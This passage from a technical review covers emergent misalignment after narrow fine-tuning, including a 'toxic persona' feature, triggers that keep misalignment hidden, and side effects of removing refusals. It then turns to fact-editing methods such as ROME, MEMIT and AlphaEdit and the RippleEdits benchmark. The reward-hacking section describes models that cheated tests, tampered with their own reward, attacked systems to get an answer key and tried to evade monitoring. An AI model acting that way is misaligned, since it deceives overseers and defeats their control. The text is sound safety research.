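Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched GPT-4o for a more interpretable version of this direction. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of the model's middle layer. They measured how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and selected 1,000 that had become more active. They then added each of these features to the original model's activations to see whether that caused misaligned answers, and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activations to see whether that stopped the misaligned answers.

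Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most powerful responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

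One explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, because people of every kind wrote the text. Fine-tuning on harmful answers may then strengthen a character who would give them, because that is the easiest way to make those answers more probable, and the character's other habits become more likely too. Some o3-mini models trained on wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

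Steering works in both directions, which is good evidence that these features help cause the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of persona directions throughout fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, while blocking random directions made no difference.

But in Wang and colleagues' tests, no single feature reproduced the pattern of behaviour of any fine-tuned model. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave advice that would harm the user.

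A rival explanation is that fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training, which would make emergent misalignment a kind of catastrophic forgetting. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, because models that started out better aligned lost more of that alignment. But it can't fully explain the effect, since Betley and colleagues produced it in a Qwen model that had never received safety training, and Wang and colleagues did the same in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested.

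### Reversing it with good data

Fine-tuning seems to repair emergent misalignment with little training. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, even though the advice has nothing to do with code.

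The repaired model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Good data from another subject had mostly suppressed the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects, but left more of the original fault in place. Some other bad behaviours also had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

Dubiński and colleagues later trained misaligned GPT-4o models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to the ordinary questions almost disappeared. When the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, as in the earlier tests, the rate of misaligned answers was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

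Mixing good and bad data from the start hid much more of the misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time normally and 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. In another test, 20% of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

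The two rules help explain this. When the data contains only bad answers, learning when to give them doesn't lower the loss. Once good answers are mixed in, a rule that tells the two situations apart does lower the loss, so the good data can teach the model when to misbehave.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how quickly the reversal happens. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the model seemed to recover after 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. They tested only one model, and the result may not apply to Wang and colleagues' experiment, but anyone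 who claims a quick repair should check for superficial differences like this one between the datasets.

### How common it is

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest test of whether the effect is general. They trained 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on secure or insecure code, using two random seeds for each. They then asked the models to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model counted as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version. This comparison excludes any damage that fine-tuning on code does in general.

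Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B showed the effect with both seeds. Three more models showed it with one seed. The effect tended to grow with model size (correlation 0.67). GPT-4o showed it clearly.

They blame overtraining, meaning training that continues after the model has learned most of the task. In the seven runs on open models where misalignment appeared, the last checkpoint before its onset had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task, so stopping there would have avoided most of the damage with little loss in task performance. They could not save checkpoints of GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. The full run was only a single pass through the data, which many developers would consider modest.

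Stopping early didn't help when, in the same study, Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of code. All 12 models became misaligned on the sentence test. Misalignment appeared early, and no checkpoint avoided it while keeping 90% of the task performance. This is partly because the test includes questions about safety and harm, and bad medical advice more or less directly teaches models to answer them badly. Lower truthfulness is better evidence of spread beyond the task, and only seven of the 12 models became less truthful.

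The figure of two in 12 therefore applies only to insecure code and to one definition of the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that rates shift substantially when different judges or thresholds are used to score the same answers, and that the usual test doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

### Predicting the spread

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the amount of spread follows a fairly simple rule. They trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, then measured how often the same behaviour appeared on others. For a given pair of subjects, the results fell close to one line:

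Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β describes how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. In an invented example with α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, if the model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions, the formula predicts unsafe answers to 31% of questions about household repairs. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the predicted rate for household repairs rises to 54%.

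Across different models and training settings, the more a model learned the trained behaviour, the more the behaviour mostly spread. Training for less time, lowering the learning rate or using LoRA reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the behaviour. This appears to contradict Schreiber and Goldstein's success with early stopping, but the difference in subject matter probably explains it. Mukherjee and colleagues trained and tested on various kinds of advice, which are closer to one another than code is to violence. Schreiber and Goldstein could not separate learning from spread with medical advice either.

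The slope for unsafe answers depended on which layers they trained. When they trained on medical advice and tested on household repairs, it was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. The choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy, which appeared about as often on new subjects as on the one used in training. If honesty spreads as readily as sycophancy, a developer who trains a model to be honest about poems may also get honesty about business plans without training for it, which would be successful propagation, not leakage. But the experiment trained sycophancy into the models, and training it out may work differently.

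### Misalignment without training

Narrow examples in a prompt can also change a model's behaviour broadly, without changing its weights. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) put examples of narrow bad behaviour in the prompt and then asked an unrelated, harmless question. With 16 examples, models from the Gemini, Kimi, Grok and Qwen families gave misaligned answers 1% to 24% of the time, depending on the model and subject. Two examples were sometimes enough to produce misaligned answers, and larger models were usually more susceptible.

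Afonin and colleagues explain this as a conflict between safety and following the context. Telling the models to prioritise safety reduced the effect, and telling them to prioritise the context increased it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the effect also depends on whether the prompt presents the examples as something to continue.

These results support the idea that the broad character already exists in the model and fine-tuning only makes it more likely to appear. They also mean that emergent misalignment is a poor argument for targeted edits in general, because Wang and colleagues produced it by activation steering. A targeted edit could also strengthen a character if the component it changes affects more than the intended behaviour.

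### What this implies for repairs

A repair uses answers that the developer believes are good, and many of these experiments included such data as a control. GPT-4o showed no emergent misalignment after training on secure code or correct advice, which is the most reassuring and direct evidence about well-meant data.

It is also a fairly easy test, because GPT-4o had written the correct answers itself, so training on them probably didn't move it far from its usual behaviour. A repair has to change the model's behaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, it became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned after five to ten steps, so even training on harmless text can have unwanted effects.

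Training on other harmless data has caused odder shifts. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which training on outdated bird classifications changed a model's apparent identity. It also cites an argument that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for normal training, which mixes in many ordinary examples. That is a fair objection to much of this research, although small repairs may well use narrow data.

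*Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which is closer to the case of factual repairs, reports that training a model against its own beliefs can make it misaligned. Teaching a model that Daniel Okoro runs Northgate also goes against its beliefs, even though the new answer is true. It would be useful to know whether the effect occurs only when the answers are false, or whenever the model believes they are.

#### Removing refusals

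Developers sometimes want a model to refuse less, for example when it rejects legitimate questions from security professionals. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two models of about 7 billion parameters to stop refusing in one area and measured refusals in six others. The size of the side effect varied by area. Removing a Mistral model's refusals about cybersecurity lowered its refusal rate there from 67% to 6% and its rate on a general safety test from 94% to 64%, but hardly changed its refusals of biased requests. In a Qwen model, the same repair affected other areas much less.

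Removing refusals in the broader safety area did more damage. The Mistral model's refusal rate fell from 96.5% to 39.5% on biased requests and from 67% to 10% on cybersecurity requests. Its MMLU score dropped by only about one point, so a capability test would have revealed almost none of this damage.

Mushtaq and colleagues could partly predict which areas would get worse. Before any training, the Mistral model's internal representation of cybersecurity overlapped most with its representation of safety, which overlapped with those of all the other areas. Adding examples of proper refusals from the affected areas restored much of what the models had lost, but not always all of it. One version of the repaired Mistral model recovered to only 56.5% on biased requests, while another recovered to 96%.

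This is close to a realistic repair, and the leakage is large, though milder than what Betley and colleagues found. The models refused fewer harmful requests, but the study did not show them volunteering malicious advice in response to innocent requests. Some of the spread is hardly surprising because the "safety" category is so broad.

#### Reward hacking

As in the goblin case, a well-meant reward can teach the wrong thing. Reward hacking occurs when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, such as fooling the tests that check its code. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat in this way also began to deceive and sabotage. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers had given a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming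 environments. The wider misbehaviour was worse when the prompts strictly forbade cheating. As with the educational control, the same behaviour appears to teach a model something worse about itself when nobody has permitted it.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI saw a more limited version of this effect in models that had learned to cheat on coding problems. The models became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight, but gave no misaligned answers to the main set of questions.

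Anthropic later ran a larger experiment, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulations, the model attacked computer systems without permission to obtain an answer key, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. Before this training, the model never carried out such attacks. The researchers tentatively suggest that reward hacking contributed to recent real incidents involving AI agents.

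The environments were realistic, but Anthropic deliberately left out its usual efforts to prevent cheating, so the result shows what a careless training run might do. The misbehaviour was also narrower than we would expect if the model had taken on a generally "evil" character. The model used harmful means to get high scores, but appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader to satisfy. If a developer repaired a model using a flawed reward, the model could therefore pass the usual test questions about boredom and world domination, and the developer could discover the side effect only when the model next had something to gain by cheating.

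## How do locate-and-edit methods rewrite a fact, and does locating it help?

Locate-and-edit methods search for a wrong fact as if it were an entry in a memory, then overwrite it with a calculated update. The way the update is calculated explains much of what these methods damage and what they fail to update. Researchers disagree about whether the search helps, because edits often work just as well in parts of the model where the search finds nothing.

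### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced both ROME and the search behind it, which they call causal tracing. The search measures which activations carry a fact while the model recalls it. It compares three runs on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers record its activations.
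2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, that activation carries information the model needs for its answer.

These results are averages over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token, over a few neighbouring layers, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. Activations at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, which is unsurprising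 because the model is about to answer there.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later moves the relevant part to the end of the prompt. In our example, the MLPs would add information about Northgate's chief executive, founder and products at the last token of "Northgate".

### The ROME update

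An MLP has two main weight matrices. The first turns the incoming vector into a list of neuron activations, and the second, W, turns that list into the MLP's output. ROME treats W as a store of keys and values. The key k is the whole list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the value v = Wk is what the model knows about the subject. To replace Voss with Okoro, ROME does the following:

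1. It calculates a key for Northgate, k*, by placing the name after a number of short random texts and averaging the neuron activations.
2. It searches for a new value, v*, that makes the model answer "Daniel Okoro" when substituted for the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Northgate is a", so that it still treats Northgate as a company.
3. It changes W in one layer so that k* produces v*.

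The last step uses this formula:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

W' is the edited matrix, and v* − Wk* is the change the developer wants in Northgate's value. C, the sum of kkᵀ over many keys, describes which keys are common in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. Multiplying k* by the inverse, C⁻¹, turns the update away from directions that many other keys share. Because (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ is a row, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is a single number, and Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, a column times a row, is a matrix the size of W.

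Multiplying W' by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*, so the edit always succeeds at its own key. Of all the matrices that map k* to v*, the formula gives the one that changes the other stored values least in total squared error, though some of those values may still change a lot.

### What happens to other keys

For any other key k, the output moves by

(v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

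The fraction on the right measures how similar k is to k*, adjusted by C. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key with no overlap. Every affected key moves along the same line, by an amount that depends only on this similarity.

Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each, W and C are both the identity matrix (which leaves a vector unchanged), k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). Then v* − Wk* = (−1, 1), the denominator is 1, and the first column of W' is (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). Let the key (1, 0) stand for Northgate, (0.6, 0.8) for its main rival, and (0, 1) for Maria Voss:

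| Subject | Key | Old output | New output | Shift | Shift wanted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northgate | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | Yes |
| Northgate's rival | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (−0.6, 0.6) | No |
| Maria Voss | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | Yes |

The rival's output moves 60% as far as Northgate's, an unintended change called leakage. Voss has lost her job, so what the model stores about her should change too, but her output doesn't move at all. This is called failed propagation. The same update causes both problems because its effect on each output depends on how similar the keys are, not on how the facts are logically related. Similar firms may well have similar keys, while a firm and its former chief executive may not.

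Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room to keep subjects apart. In the original tests, ROME made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, each inserting a false fact. It succeeded on 96.4% of rephrasings and kept 75.4% of neighbouring facts right, compared with 78.1% in the unedited model, so leakage to other subjects was small. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer scored 87.9% and 40.4% on the same measures. The ROME paper also acknowledges the propagation problem. Its edits work in one direction only, so a developer who teaches a model that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark needs a second edit before the model will name the Space Needle when asked about Seattle's landmark.

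### The same key for every question about a subject

Questions about the edited subject cause more trouble. A transformer reads from left to right, so the key it computes at the last token of "Northgate" is the same whether the sentence continues "is run by" or "was founded by". The new value has to change the answer to one question without changing the answer to the other, but ROME's search for v* checks only the edited question and the "Northgate is a" prompt.

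Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, measured the result with MEMIT, ROME's successor. When asked about a different property of the edited subject, three edited models gave the inserted answer a higher probability than the correct one in 70–75% of cases, up from 2–6% before editing. This is like rating Okoro as more likely than the real founder to have founded Northgate. When asked about the edited property of a different subject, such as the rival's chief executive, the models favored the inserted answer in only 18–21% of cases, up from 10–16%.

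One would expect this from an update that is triggered by subjects and not by questions. It probably also explains why AlphaEdit, which edits the same kind of location, leaked so much more on RippleEdits than in Shi's tests.

Edits propagate better if the model can reason in steps. Ye and colleagues asked edited models multi-step questions in an ordinary chat. Qwen3.5-9B scored 6.4 out of 100 for using the new fact correctly before a ROME edit and 65.8 after it. The model usually stated the edited fact first and then reasoned from it. An edit to Northgate's entry can therefore change the answer to a question about the Kestrel if the model writes out "Northgate" while reasoning.

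### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact into one layer. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed MEMIT to insert thousands of facts at once. It collects the new keys as the columns of a matrix K₁ and the changes wanted in their values as the columns of R, then calculates

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

and adds Δ to W. C₀ plays the same role as C, but the developer also multiplies it by a constant that sets how much the old associations count against the new ones. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME and MEMIT pursue the same goal, but ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT accepts a compromise that minimises the total squared error on old and new associations. In the two-number example, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would move Northgate's output only halfway to its target, to (0.5,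 0.5). The rival's output would shift by (−0.3, 0.3), half as much as before. The ratio between the wanted and unwanted shifts is the same, so the compromise has weakened the edit without making it more precise.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, based on the idea that small changes to many weights are safer than a large change to a few. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. It makes about a sixth of the change in layer 3, recalculates the activations, makes a fifth of what remains in layer 4, and so on.

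AlphaEdit adds a stricter form of protection. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀. They then restrict the update to the null space of these keys, which means that the update must give zero when multiplied by any of them. To do this, they multiply the update by a projection matrix P, which removes every direction that the preserved keys use. The edited matrix then satisfies

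(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the preserved facts keep their old values exactly. Because P doesn't depend on the new facts, the developer needs to calculate it only once. AlphaEdit drops MEMIT's C₀ from the formula, since P already protects old knowledge, and adds a term that keeps the update small and another that protects earlier edits.

In the small example, protecting the rival's key moves the leakage to Voss, whose key isn't on the preserved list. Suppose the rival's key, (0.6, 0.8), is on the list and Northgate's output must still move by (−1, 1). If we ignore the term that keeps the update small, only one update meets both conditions, and it shifts Voss's output by (0.75, −0.75), the opposite direction to Northgate's. If the developer protects Voss's key as well, no edit is possible, because the two preserved keys use up both dimensions.

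A real model has many more dimensions, but 100,000 keys use nearly all of them to some extent. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused if the preserved keys use it only slightly (an eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ below 0.01). Sugawara and Okada (2026) point out in *FedAlphaEdit* that AlphaEdit's guarantee is exact only if the null space is exact, and that estimating the null space from a finite sample of keys lets some leakage through. The guarantee also doesn't cover facts outside the sample. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 67.9% on neighbouring facts, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT and 89.5% for the unedited model.

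### Does tracing find the right place to edit?

All three methods use causal tracing results, averaged over many facts, to help choose which layers to edit. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers where tracing shows the strongest effect for that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J already got right. For many of these facts, the strongest effects were outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit.

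They traced each fact separately, used ROME to edit it at each of nine layers in turn, and recorded how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer. They then asked how much of the variation in success they could predict:

- The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%.
- The tracing result alone explained 1.6%.
- The two together explained 94.8%.

At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful where tracing showed a stronger effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, edit success and tracing effect were almost unrelated.

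ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored rephrasings and neighbouring facts, used another dataset or edited GPT-2 XL. They also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and changed the task to erasing a fact, strengthening it, or replacing it with whatever the model output when noise was added to the subject. Across all these combinations, layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing result explained at most another 3.2%.

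Tracing was most useful in a task designed to resemble it, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Even there it added only about 3%, and nobody needs such an edit in practice.

Hase and colleagues think tracing does show where a model carries information as it answers, but that this is a different question from where a developer should intervene. Since each layer adds its output to a running total, a strong edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They sum this up as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this is puzzling, because rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that where information enters should matter.

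They also credit tracing with showing the importance of the last subject token. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found more support for this in models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. MEMIT worked best at the last subject token and much less well at tokens after the subject. The best layers overlapped with those tracing identified but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing them.

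Tracing can also point to different layers for different wordings of the same fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three prompts about the Eiffel Tower being in Paris led to layers 16, 12 and 20. These are illustrations, not a systematic test, but they leave no obvious layer for an edit meant to cover every wording. Further training can also move the tracing peak. *Moir* (2026) reports that it shifted from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning of a Qwen3 model, although the paper still uses tracing to choose its layers.

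### Is a successful edit evidence of location?

Researchers often take a successful edit as proof that they have found where a model stores something. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model. An earlier method picked the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones, then added a fixed direction to their outputs. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this worked much better than editing 16 random heads in the same way, which seems to be strong evidence for the location.

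They then replaced the fixed direction with the best edit they could train for each set of heads. The random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both nearly matched training across all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them were each enough on their own. The selected heads had done better earlier because the fixed direction was a crude edit that happened to suit them.

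There is a similar result for unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions removed knowledge as effectively as changing regions selected for the purpose.

These findings undermine the argument that a successful edit must have been made in the right location, but they don't show that location is irrelevant to side effects. Wang and Veitch mainly scored whether answers were truthful and informative, so edits to two different heads could score equally well and still have different side effects.

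### Choosing a good layer for all facts

The results of Hase and colleagues leave open the possibility that some layers are better to edit than others, whatever the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, looked for such layers in three models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. They tried ROME-style edits at every layer to find the best one for each fact, then compared the results with those from editing every fact at the same layer. On ZsRE, Llama 2 7B had a success rate of 96.9% with the best layer for each fact and 96.7% with the best fixed layer. The gap was larger on a dataset of biographies, where GPT-2 XL had a success rate of 89.0% with the best layer for each fact and 82.6% with the best fixed layer. The good layers differed between models but were much the same across datasets. In most cases, then, a developer gains little by locating each fact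 separately.

Datta and colleagues also propose a quick way to find a good layer. They calculate the loss gradients for the old and new answers on a small sample of facts, then pick the layer where the two gradients agree most. In GPT-2 XL, the resulting layers beat those from causal tracing by an average of 1.9% on a combined score. They beat randomly chosen layers by 8.7% across the three models, so the choice of layer matters somewhat. Most of the gain came from the model giving the new answer more often. In GPT-2 XL, success on rephrasings rose from 59% with random layers to 82%, while locality fell slightly, from 97.0% to 95.4%. Locality also fell slightly in Gemma 3 12B but rose slightly in Llama 2.

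*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a Gemma 3 model that handles images as well as text. Choosing layers by tracing, rather than always editing the last three, made almost no difference to the standard scores. On more detailed tests, it raised generalisation from 70.9% to 75.0% but lowered locality from 19.8% to 17.4%. In both studies, choosing layers better helped generalisation more than locality.

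### Locating the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case for localisation in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, and found that editing the components it selects often works no better than training the whole model. But they attribute this to how tracing selects components rather than to localisation itself. Tracing ranks components by their effect on the final answer, which they argue favours the wrong stage of recall.

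In their account, a model recalls an athlete's sport in two stages. First, some MLPs look up the sport and add it to the vector for the athlete's name. Later components then extract it and turn it into an answer. Repairing the extraction stage can change the answer to one form of question but leave the old fact in the model's activations, where another form of question may still retrieve it. Repairing the lookup stage should change the answer to every form of question.

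To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers, using the new answers together with unedited facts and general text. Their repair is therefore targeted fine-tuning, whereas ROME calculates its update. For comparison, they trained the same number of weights in components chosen by tracing or at random, and also trained all the MLPs and the whole model.

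The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving 16 or 64 athletes a new sport. All the repairs were trained on sentence completion, but only the lookup repair carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where it beat the others by more than 40%. The researchers also retrained each repaired model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, to test whether it would recover the other half. Models repaired with tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly lost facts, compared with about 20% for those repaired with lookup.

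This is good evidence that the lookup repair changed the fact more thoroughly. The evidence on leakage is weaker, because the other repairs disturbed neighbouring facts only slightly more on CounterFact. Most of the repairs also performed about equally at changing every athlete in one sport to golf. The relearning test was informative for only one of the tasks, because in the others the models relearned either too easily or hardly at all. The method also takes some manual analysis, which could burden a developer with many kinds of fault.

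Guo and colleagues present their results as a qualification of Hase and colleagues' paper, and the two are compatible. Hase and colleagues showed that tracing a particular fact gives almost no information about where to edit it. Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for a whole group of facts, and judged the repairs by harder tests than whether the new answer had become more probable. Knowing roughly how a model recalls facts can help a developer choose where to intervene, even if tracing each fact individually does not.

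### What else affects precision

Ordinary settings such as the learning rate may matter more than the location of the edit. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all search for the new value v* with a learning rate of 0.5. Ye and colleagues found that this rate pushes v* far outside the range of the model's normal activations. They lowered the rate to 0.01 in MEMIT and changed nothing else. On a Llama model, this worked better than a version of MEMIT with three additional constraints. Those constraints were based on research into how models recall facts and were meant to stop the edited answer from appearing in response to other questions. The result of comparing a targeted edit with fine-tuning could therefore depend on a setting that developers have copied from one method to the next.

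How a model arranges its knowledge also matters. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and algorithms fixed. With all three unlearning algorithms, models that represented the unwanted knowledge more separately from the rest lost less of the knowledge they were meant to keep. This fits the two-number example, in which the edit affected the rival because its key overlapped with Northgate's. If the result also holds for editing, the model's original training determines part of the leakage, and even locating the fact perfectly would not remove that part.

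## Does one edited fact reach what follows from it and leave the rest alone?

Editing methods are much better at changing one answer than at changing what follows from it, and they often damage other facts about the same subject. Putting the new fact in the prompt usually works better. Even the success rates for the edited question are inflated, because the usual tests give the model part of the right answer.

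### The RippleEdits benchmark

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Some of its edits add real facts that are too recent for the models to know. Others replace a true fact with a false one, about either a random subject or a popular one. (The paper gives the total as 5,000, but the three groups it lists add up to 4,000.)

Their running example gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table gives an example for each of the six criteria and shows how often LLaMA 7B answered correctly after edits to popular subjects. One column shows results for edits made with ROME, and the other shows results when the researchers left the weights unchanged and started the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact.

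| Criterion | Correct answer after the edit | ROME | New fact in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | 22.0% | 57.2% |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 37.4% | 85.1% |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 16.2% | 67.6% |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe | 100% | 100% |
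| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 20.6% | 78.0% |

In the Northgate example, compositionality I covers Okoro's birthplace and compositionality II covers the question about the Kestrel. The scores count only edits that worked and questions the model could answer beforehand. So after a ROME edit, the model correctly answered only about a fifth of the questions it had previously gotten right about the subject's other properties.

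The study also tested two other editing methods, MEMIT and MEND, and other open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. MEND trains a second network to turn the gradient from one example into a more local update. Stating the fact in the prompt gave a higher average score than ROME in five of six comparisons.

Many of the failures were worse than out-of-date answers. When LLaMA answered wrongly after a ROME edit, it gave the old answer in only 20.5% of the cases the researchers checked. It gave no real answer in 45%, and a new wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. Edits also reached logical consequences much less often when the subject was popular. With GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, possibly because more facts depend on a well-known subject.

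### Later scores

These models are now old, but newer methods have closed little of the gap when they edit one fact at a time. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, tested every method on the same 100 edits from RippleEdits. GPT-J scored 40% with the new fact in the prompt, 14% after AlphaEdit, 13% after ROME and 7% without any edit. Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, scored 44% with the new fact in the prompt, 17% after AlphaEdit and 15% after ROME, the same as without any edit.

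Using the same edits matters because the original rule scores only successful edits, which can make methods hard to compare. When Park and Jo followed it, between 18 and 99 of their 100 edits passed the check, depending on the model and method, so each score came from a different set of facts.

AlphaEdit is weaker on some tests than others. *SUIT* (2025) reports that, for 100 single edits to popular subjects, AlphaEdit scored 48% on compositionality I, 21% on logical generalisation and zero on compositionality II. The paper's own method, also called SUIT, scored zero on compositionality II as well. These results match the pattern in Shi's tests, described earlier.

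The highest recent scores come from JNO, a method that Huang and colleagues published in June 2026. For each edit, it lists related facts that should change and others that should not. It then calculates new values for all the facts that should change together, with a penalty for disturbing the others, and rejects the edit if the result looks poor. On Llama 3 8B, JNO scored between 58% and 73% on the five measures of propagation and leakage, while AlphaEdit scored between 41% and 63%.

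But Huang and colleagues gave every method the related facts along with the requested one, and applied the requests in successive batches of ten. JNO's scores are good evidence that an editor can write a group of related facts consistently, but not that one edit can reach consequences nobody has listed.

Putting facts in the prompt requires the developer to store the new facts, find the relevant ones for each question and insert them. It also makes the input longer. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), one such method used an average of 775 input tokens per question, compared with 32 for a model that had learned the facts in training.

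### Why consequences stay behind

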